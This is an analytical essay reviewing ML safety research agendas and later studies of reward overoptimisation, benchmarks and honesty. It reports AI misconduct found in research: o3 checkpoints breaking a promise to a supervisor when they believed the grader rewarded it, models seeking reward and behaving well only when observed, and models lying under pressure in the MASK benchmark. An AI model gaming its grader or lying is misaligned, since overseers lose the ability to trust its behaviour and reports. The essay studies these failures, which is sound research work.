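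Larger proxies had a smaller β, which the researchers interpret as greater robustness. Halving β with α unchanged doubles both the best achievable score and the distance at which it occurs, so this result supports the 2021 argument. But the study covers only the milder part of the problem. Its models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that their laws may no longer hold once models can. The gold model also can't reveal errors that human judges make, such as preferring an answer that only looks right.

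Developers can't escape the problem just by dropping the separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted methods that train a language model directly on preferences. More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

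√min{log M, K}

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the permitted divergence. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further optimisation gains nothing and risks doing harm. If data are the limit, doubling the gain means raising M to its fourth power, so a developer with a thousand comparisons would need about a trillion. The theory behind the law unrealistically treats the merits of different answers as independent, but the law fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons closely.

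### Models that learn what the grader wants

A model can also learn about the process that grades it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that does what its developers intend.

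Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the automatic grader favoured one thing and OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. If both copies do what the grader favours, the model is putting the grader's preference ahead of the leadership's. The contrast is necessary because a model that learns only what the grader favours may reasonably conclude that users like it too. Stating the preference in a prompt would also work badly, since a capable model might recognise the test.

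Højmark and colleagues applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but then could finish its work only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training.

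The same trend appeared in trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models' tendency to favor the grader over other authorities grew during training, while the balance between users, leadership and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little. However, the evidence was mixed on two of the four main task sets, and all the tests involved coding or similar agent work. The o3 versions were also not finished products. The result shows what reinforcement learning can do without safety training, but not how much of the tendency safety training would remove.

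The 2021 remedy of making graders more robust has a limit. A perfectly robust grader would stop a model from earning reward for bad answers, but a model that behaved well only to earn reward would still score perfectly, so training would put no pressure on it to change. Problems would appear later, when the grader was absent or the model thought it was. Robust rewards seem necessary if developers optimise hard against them, but developers also need to know why a model behaves well.

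### Goals that change and effects nobody wanted

A proxy for human values can become outdated even if nobody games it. People's views on the rights of others have changed within living memory, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect new moral questions, such as what to do if many people spend most of their time talking to chatbots. They use the term "value clarification" for building systems that help answer such questions. Its aim is to find faults in people's current values, whereas value learning is meant only to capture them. They suggest starting with a system that does well in the philosophy olympiad, and later simulating how people's views would settle after long deliberation.

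It is the most speculative of the five problems. In 2022 Hendrycks and a co-author summed up existing work on it as "Nothing." They also listed objections, including that nobody would trust moral progress that came from a machine. This objection is hard to answer technically, because people who could check the machine's reasoning themselves would have less need of its help.

The last problem, unintended consequences, covers outcomes that neither the person who set the goal nor the system pursuing it intended. The remedies include agents that prefer reversible actions, stay within constraints and leave alone anything whose value is unclear. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* also includes self-preservation and power-seeking under this problem, in a single sentence. By 2022, the companion post treated avoiding excess power as a separate research area.

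The paper's main ML example of an unintended consequence is platforms that maximised clicks and ended up addicting their users. Clicks are also its example of a poor measure under value learning, and the same case would fit equally well under proxy gaming. The headings describe places where a researcher might intervene, so one failure can fall under several of them.

The boundaries between research areas aren't firm either. The 2021 paper calls progress in robustness and monitoring "key" to reducing proxy gaming, with monitoring needed to catch a model that deceives the people whose approval it is maximising. The same paper puts honesty under monitoring, because honest outputs help an overseer understand a model. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika listed dishonesty under alignment, as a hazard in the model itself. Both placements make sense, but anyone who counts research by area will get different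 totals depending on which paper they follow.

### What became of scalable oversight

The 2021 paper kept the part of scalable oversight about claims that are hard for people to check. It largely dropped the question of how much good behaviour developers can get from a limited amount of human judgement. That question differs from proxy gaming, because a reward can be accurate whenever someone provides it and still be too expensive to provide often.

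Researchers have since taken up the missing question under other names. Aouad and colleagues ask how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support, which is very close to the 2016 problem but expressed with a formula. Gao and colleagues had already estimated the value of fresh feedback. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model each time, raises the final gold score by βd log k.

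Programmers now regularly struggle with oversight too, because AI writes code faster than people can review it. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* proposes that people define, once for each class of tasks, how to generate a precise specification of correct results. A computer then checks each result against its specification, so human effort stays constant as the number of tasks grows. This works for jobs like translating code between languages, where people can define success exactly. It wouldn't help much with judging whether a model's advice is wise, so the 2021 proposal for adversarial truth-finding is still relevant there.

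### Cyber defence

Systemic safety concerns hazards around the model. In 2021 it had two research directions, one of which was machine learning for cybersecurity. An attacker who breaks into ordinary software can take control of the AI system that runs on it or steal a private model. AI could also make hacking accessible to people without specialised skills. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore wanted AI that detects intruders, finds flaws in code and eventually repairs them. They advised researchers to choose techniques that are "clearly defensive".

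Finding flaws does not fit that description very well. In February 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software during testing. Fixing a flaw and exploiting it both require knowing about it, so whether the discovery helps defence depends on who learns of it first and how quickly everyone installs the repair. Anthropic later gave only vetted partners access to another model, Claude Mythos Preview. Restricting access protects defenders but leaves the technique as dangerous as before.

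Mathematical proof is a better candidate. Formal verification proves that a program has a stated property, such as never making a certain kind of memory error. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues for proving flaws absent instead of racing to patch them, though Galois works in formal verification and has an interest in the conclusion. Galois argues that AI can now automate the hardest and slowest parts of verification because models have become so good at mathematical reasoning. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* called in 2021 for models that could find and fix flaws, and proving their absence would go further.

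A proof covers only the property that someone has stated, so it does not rule out other kinds of error. But it is of little use to an attacker, whereas skill at finding flaws helps both attackers and defenders. "Clearly defensive" therefore seems to describe some products of security research better than the skills that produce them.

### Forecasts and decisions

The other direction was to improve decision making by institutions that control powerful AI. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* proposed systems that forecast political and other events, and advisory systems that raise questions and options leaders have missed.

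AI forecasting has come close to what was hoped for in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots with ten professional forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus. The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and the lack of a clear difference doesn't prove that the two sides are equal. But de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports a similar result from the Forecasting Research Institute, whose benchmark could no longer distinguish AI agents from skilled human forecasters. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had judged that the best models couldn't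 compete.

But good decisions require more than accurate forecasts. Tournament organisers supply the questions, so the results don't show whether AI can identify the questions leaders should ask, or that leaders would listen to the answers. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" warned that people might rely too heavily on such a tool or take more risks because they had it. Both sides of a conflict can also use a good forecast, so this research is no more clearly defensive than a search for software flaws.

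### Causes outside the model

Hendrycks and Mazeika take a much wider view of systemic hazards than these two tools suggest. They include safety culture, competitive pressure, the resources of safety teams, and whether a field rewards safety work. They also reject the search for a single root cause, arguing that many factors contribute to a failure in a complex system, some of them indirectly or through feedback loops. A researcher who must link every project to one particular failure will overlook these indirect factors.

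The UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise, for example, involved an alignment failure, but also an open internet connection and missing safeguards, which people could have changed that day.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) raise the related objection that few earlier lists of safety problems were based on real deployments and disasters. They ask whether the vocabulary that came from these lists is adequate for making systems safe in practice. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which Dobbe co-wrote, describes a "sociotechnical gap" between what society needs from a system and what technology can provide. Dobbe repeated the criticism in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report.

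"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" anticipates part of Raji and Dobbe's complaint, though it wasn't written as a reply. It says that its list of systemic problems is not exhaustive, that technical solutions have limits, and that policy and governance will be integral to safe deployment. Hendrycks and colleagues concentrate on technical work because they expect most of their readers to be technical researchers. This is a fair defence of what they left out, but it doesn't answer the point about method, because a list based on readers' skills may differ from one based on a study of accidents, even if both contain only technical problems.

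### Four layers of cheese

The 2021 paper's case for working on all four areas uses a picture from accident research. Each safety measure is like a slice of Swiss cheese, with holes that let some hazards through. Stack several slices and a hazard gets through only where the holes line up. If four layers each miss 10% of hazards, and they fail independently, then

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

and one hazard in 10,000 gets through. If all four miss the same hazards, one in ten gets through and three of the layers add nothing.

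Even a small overlap in what the layers miss lets many more hazards through. Suppose each layer still misses 10% of hazards, but 1% of hazards get past every layer and the layers' other failures are independent. About one hazard in 100 then gets through, a hundred times as many as if all the failures were independent.

Reward-seeking could cause alignment training and alignment tests to miss the same hazard. Højmark and colleagues argue that it may weaken training, because the model learns what the trainers reward without changing its aims, and tests, because the model does what it thinks the testers want. Using a model to monitor copies of itself carries a similar risk. A new safety layer that catches half of all hazards, but fails independently of the other layers, would halve the number that get through. A layer that catches 90% would not reduce that number at all if it missed exactly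 the hazards that the other layers already miss.

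## Does safety research make AI safer or only more capable? The 2022 sequel

A new layer of defence lowers overall risk only if the research behind it doesn't add hazards elsewhere. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that safety research can make models more capable in general, with mixed effects on risk, and they ask researchers to show that their work does more than increase capabilities. They also openly discuss existential risk from AI, citing estimates that put it below 10% over the next century.

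### Eight hazards and twelve problems

Hendrycks and Mazeika list eight hazards that they call speculative: weaponisation, enfeeblement, eroded epistemics (people becoming less able to work out what is true), proxy misspecification (AI pursuing a flawed measure of what people value), value lock-in, emergent functionality (unexpected abilities or goals), deception and power-seeking.

Enfeeblement could begin with ordinary business decisions. Organisations hand work to AI to keep up with faster competitors, and the people they displace find it hard to return. Others then have less reason to learn the skills, until people depend on machines and can no longer govern themselves. Value lock-in could begin if the cost of computing power and data leaves only a few groups with the strongest AI. A regime that controlled it could enforce its values through surveillance and censorship, and people who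 depended on the technology might be unable to resist. In both cases the AI could work exactly as its designers intended, so neither is an accident in the 2016 sense.

The new list also has twelve problems, but some are different. It adds transparency (understanding a model's inner workings), power aversion (getting models not to acquire more power than they need) and cooperative AI (helping people and AI systems avoid failures of cooperation). Rare events no longer have their own heading, though anomaly detection still covers spotting them. Proxy gaming also lost its heading because, as Hendrycks and a co-author explained in the companion forum post, it looked like adversarial robustness, anomaly detection and the detection of emergent functions, applied to agents. That description fits reward-seeking poorly, since a more robust grader would not cure it.

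The forum post rates each problem from one to three on importance (how much risk solving it would remove), neglectedness (how few people work on it) and tractability (how much progress extra resources would bring).

| Area | Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial robustness | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Monitoring | Anomaly detection | 3 | 2 | 2 |
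| Monitoring | Interpretable uncertainty (including calibration) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Monitoring | Transparency | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Monitoring | Trojans (backdoors) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Alignment | Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Alignment | Power aversion | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Alignment | Moral decision-making | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Alignment | Value clarification | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Systemic safety | ML for cyberdefence | 2 | 3 | 3 |
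| Systemic safety | ML for improving epistemics (including forecasting) | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Systemic safety | Cooperative AI | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Nine of the twelve get the top mark for importance, so their ranking depends mostly on the other two columns. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that researchers should use the product of the three factors to guide their choice of project. By that measure, honest AI, power aversion, moral decision-making and cyberdefence tie at 18 out of a possible 27, and transparency comes last with 3. They intend this advice for individual researchers, because if the whole field followed it, a crowded problem would soon become neglected.

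The ratings can also become outdated. For example, transparency scored low on tractability partly because researchers had not managed to find functions that someone else had planted in a model. Teams at Anthropic did so in 2025, partly by examining the model's internal workings.

### When a better safety score isn't enough

The 2022 paper's central argument starts from the mixed effects of general capabilities, meaning broad abilities such as reasoning, planning and accuracy on ordinary tasks. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes and may help people decide more wisely, but it can also do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues bad aims.

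Many safety scores rise with these abilities. Pretraining, in which a model learns from a large general dataset before specialised training, makes models more accurate and improves several measures of robustness and monitoring. A better safety score therefore doesn't by itself show that a system is safer, because the same change may have increased other risks. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the term "capabilities externality" for an increase in general capabilities that is a side effect of safety work. They want researchers to report both the safety score and the externality.

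Suppose that among ordinary image classifiers, each extra percentage point of accuracy brings an extra half point on an anomaly detection test (these numbers are invented). A researcher builds models B and C from model A.

| Model | Accuracy | Anomaly detection | Detection predicted from accuracy | Gain beyond prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 70% | 68% | 60% | 8 points |
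| C | 86% | 68% | 68% | 0 |

The last column is

ΔS − bΔC

where ΔS is the change in the safety score, ΔC the change in capability, and b the usual gain in safety per point of capability. For model C this is 8 − 0.5 × 16, or zero. Anyone who reported only anomaly detection would present B and C as equal successes, yet ordinary work on accuracy would have produced C's improvement anyway. C might still be the better model to use. Its wider abilities could bring hazards that the detection score doesn't measure, however, so its effect on overall risk is less clear than B's.

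Hendrycks and Mazeika write about improving a "safety-capabilities ratio", which works better as a figure of speech than as a measure, because a researcher could raise a literal ratio by making a model less accurate. Their stricter suggestion, to improve safety while leaving capabilities about the same, is easier to apply, and model B meets it.

### Human preferences and truthfulness

Learning from human preferences, as developers do when they train reward models, is one of two popular kinds of safety research that do badly by this standard. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that users prefer smarter models. If people reward better summaries and code, the training makes the model better at summarising and coding, whether or not it makes the model safer. Hendrycks and Mazeika expect modelling lasting values such as friendship to have smaller side effects on capabilities.

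The other is truthfulness, which they divide into accuracy, calibration and honesty. Accuracy is already the main aim of ordinary AI research, so they advise safety researchers to focus on calibration and honesty. Otherwise, a company that trains a larger model with more factual knowledge could announce that it had made its AI more truthful.

### Objections

Some researchers think they must advance capabilities to study long-term safety problems, for instance because they can't study how a model that reasons well fails until one exists. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that researchers can already study plenty of neglected problems, and that they can use the capabilities the rest of the field develops. This is persuasive as long as the rest of the field keeps advancing capabilities, as it has so far.

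Well-intentioned teams may also argue that they should race to build strong AI before less careful rivals do. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that anyone could reliably keep a large lead, and they say that even a team with one might reduce risk more by putting more resources into safety. The remaining objection in the paper is that safety work creates a false sense of security and so leads companies to release models earlier. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many companies at the time had no credible safety effort, but they concede that the field should watch for the problem in future. That reply is weaker now that leading developers publish long safety assessments whose reassurances outsiders dispute.

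In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work from 2017 to 2020 on learning from human preferences, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He wanted people to judge such research by whether it addressed real alignment problems, and did not think all of it was good.

In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic argued that RLHF had made ChatGPT a success, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano replied that imitating good conversations would have worked nearly as well, and that someone else would have developed RLHF anyway. He believed that the team of John Schulman, a co-author of the 2021 agenda, had built ChatGPT and would have developed RLHF or something equally good. He guessed that advanced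 AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, while the critic estimated eight to sixteen weeks.

Christiano's reply shows a gap in the 2022 test. Measuring a method's effect on accuracy can show that it makes a model more capable, but not how much sooner the research leads to a capable model. The same reasoning also reduces the credit RLHF research deserves for safety, because if others would soon have developed the method, its safety benefits would have arrived soon as well.

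*My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, a review by an engineer from the oil and gas industry, makes a different complaint, about the hazards themselves. It assesses a course by Hendrycks that covers the same four areas. The reviewer wanted concrete threat models, step-by-step accounts of how today's systems could lead to catastrophe and how the techniques taught would prevent it. The reviewer found weaponised AI the clearest case, but thought the course was vague about how deceptive or persuasive AI could lead to an existential catastrophe. Thomas Woodside, who helped to make the course, replied that this part was unfinished.

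Hendrycks and Mazeika emphasize indirect causes, so they have a reason not to demand a direct causal path for every project. But without at least a rough path, it is hard to judge whether a project should score three or one for importance.

The reviewer also doubted that making image classifiers resist attacks was any different from making them more capable. Woodside replied that robust models tend to be less accurate. Researchers can settle this question by measurement.

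### Testing the benchmarks

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Mazeika and Hendrycks, ran the first large test of how closely safety benchmarks track capability. The title is their word for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores along which the models differed most. This combination served as each model's capabilities score and accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models. A separate analysis of 27 base models, which had not had chat training, gave broadly similar results.

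Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between the capabilities score and each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means that the more capable of any two models always scores as safer, and a negative one means that more capable models tend to score as less safe. For comparison, the ordinary benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
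|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| GCG | Resisting automatically generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Not seeking power in text games | −46.1% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
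| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. The results for TruthfulQA and MT-Bench fit what Hendrycks and Mazeika had said about truthfulness and human preferences. Two benchmarks that Hendrycks had helped create, ImageNet-A and ETHICS, also tracked capability. Scores on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural images, had a 97.9% correlation with ordinary accuracy. Scores on ETHICS, which tests whether a model can identify what is right, improved with capability, but scores on MACHIAVELLI, which tests how a model acts, did not.

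The reviewer and Woodside were each partly right about robustness. Scores on ImageNet-A tracked accuracy very closely, but resistance to attacks that search for a harmful change to each image had a correlation of −41.8% with accuracy.

For calibration, the answer depends on the formula. The Brier score, which measures the squared gap between predicted probabilities and what happens, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy among chat models. Another measure, root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. If q is the share of answers that are right at stated confidence c, the Brier score amounts to

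average of (q − c)² + average of q(1 − q)

The Brier score is the sum of calibration error and a term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, as is one that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09. Lower scores are better, so the more accurate model looks better calibrated even though both are equally well calibrated.

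The case against research on scalable oversight is less convincing. Ren and colleagues show that scores on QuALITY and the science test GPQA rise with capability. But researchers use these tests to provide hard questions for oversight experiments, so a model's raw score does not measure how well people can supervise it.

### Newer models and their safety training

Correlations across past models can also mislead because newer models tend to be more capable and have more safety training. If that training makes them refuse harmful requests, refusal will seem to come with capability. But if developers start removing knowledge about weapons from their best models, the strong negative correlation for WMDP will weaken or reverse. Choosing models selectively could also make a benchmark look more or less independent of capability than it is. Ren and colleagues recommend measuring the correlations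 again as training methods change.

*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) gives a model one point for refusing a harmful request and none for complying fully. In an extreme case, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored a perfect 1.00 only because a moderation filter blocked every attack before it reached the model. Those scores don't measure the models' own behaviour, and a correlation that included them would partly reflect which companies run filters.

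Comparing models from the same developer removes some of this confusion. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), which audits safety benchmarks for AI agents, found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and its misalignment measure across 21 models. The correlation was −0.16 across 40 models, including newer ones, but the uncertainty was too large to be sure that the relationship had weakened. Within single organisations, some correlations were positive and some negative, and they averaged near zero. Models with similar capabilities from different organisations also differed in safety, which suggests that developers' choices matter a good deal.

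*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests whether AI can apply abstract human rights to people's actual lives, also shows little or no gain in safety from more capable models in the same family. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability, but its average harm score, on which higher is safer, was 0.09 lower. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.61 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability and only 0.11 higher on safety.

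### Honesty without accuracy

Hendrycks and Mazeika had advised researchers to work on honesty separately from accuracy, which requires a way to measure honesty on its own. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), including Mazeika and Hendrycks, built such a measure in *The MASK Benchmark*. Each of its roughly 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to state something false, perhaps in a press statement. The researchers also ask the question neutrally three times, with further checks for yes-or-no facts, to find out what the model believes. Another language model identifies the answer each reply commits to, and a program compares the answers given under pressure with the neutral ones.

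MASK counts a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief. A false belief counts against accuracy rather than honesty. If a model contradicts itself even without pressure, MASK treats it as having no belief, so not every inconsistency counts as dishonesty. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists MASK's six kinds of pressure, which include asking a model to continue a draft that contains falsehoods and testing whether it will defend a falsehood it has already told.

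The researchers tested 30 models. Among the leading models of early 2025, Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Across 27 models, training compute (the amount of calculation used in training) had an 87.3% rank correlation with accuracy and a −59.9% correlation with honesty, so models trained with more compute tended to be more accurate but less honest.

The negative figure may exaggerate how much honesty declines. Ren and colleagues define the honesty score as one minus the share of lies, so a model also gets credit for evading a question or having no consistent belief. A weak model may score well partly because it doesn't know enough to lie. MASK also leaves out deception by omission, and its automated verdicts matched human labels 86.4% of the time. MASK still shows that a developer can't infer honesty from a rise in factual accuracy.

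### The x-risk sheet

Hendrycks and Mazeika also designed a fifteen-question form, called an x-risk sheet, to help authors examine their own projects. Seven questions need written answers. Authors explain how their work could reduce existential risk directly or indirectly, describe a future in which it might prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life, and name a way in which it might speed up general capabilities. Describing a future scenario partly provides the concrete threat models that the course's reviewer wanted.

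The other eight questions are checkboxes, and a tick is a warning sign but not conclusive. Four concern whether the work will last. They cover fragile results, problems on which no system could do much better than people, dependence on human reliability, and methods that companies would avoid because they reduce performance too much. Hendrycks and Mazeika include the comparison with people because future human-level AI might solve such a problem without special research. The remaining four concern externalities: work on ordinary capability tasks, help with general goals such as reasoning or efficiency, skills that correlate with human intelligence or education, and safety gains that depend on advancing capabilities.

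One of the five completed examples covers adversarial training, which teaches an image classifier to resist attacks by attacking it during training. The example has no ticks for externalities, because the method lowers accuracy on normal images. It has a tick for competitive pressure for the same reason, and most image classifiers in use don't have this training, according to the sheet. A method can therefore pass the externalities test partly because it makes a model worse, which also makes companies less likely to adopt it.

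The answers depend heavily on the judgement of whoever fills in the form. In the example for Jiminy Cricket, a set of text games that test moral behaviour, the researchers acknowledge that they made a language model run more efficiently, but they left the box for general goals empty because they considered the effect minor. For a theoretical paper on power-seeking, the answer to the question about speeding up capabilities or existential risks is "N/A", although the question is meant to make authors argue against their own work.

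Hendrycks and Mazeika supplied a template that authors could add to their papers, but it is unclear how many have used it. Their advice to measure capability alongside safety has had a clearer influence. *Safetywashing* recommended reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability, and two years later *Safety, or Just Capability?* applied this kind of test to agent benchmarks.
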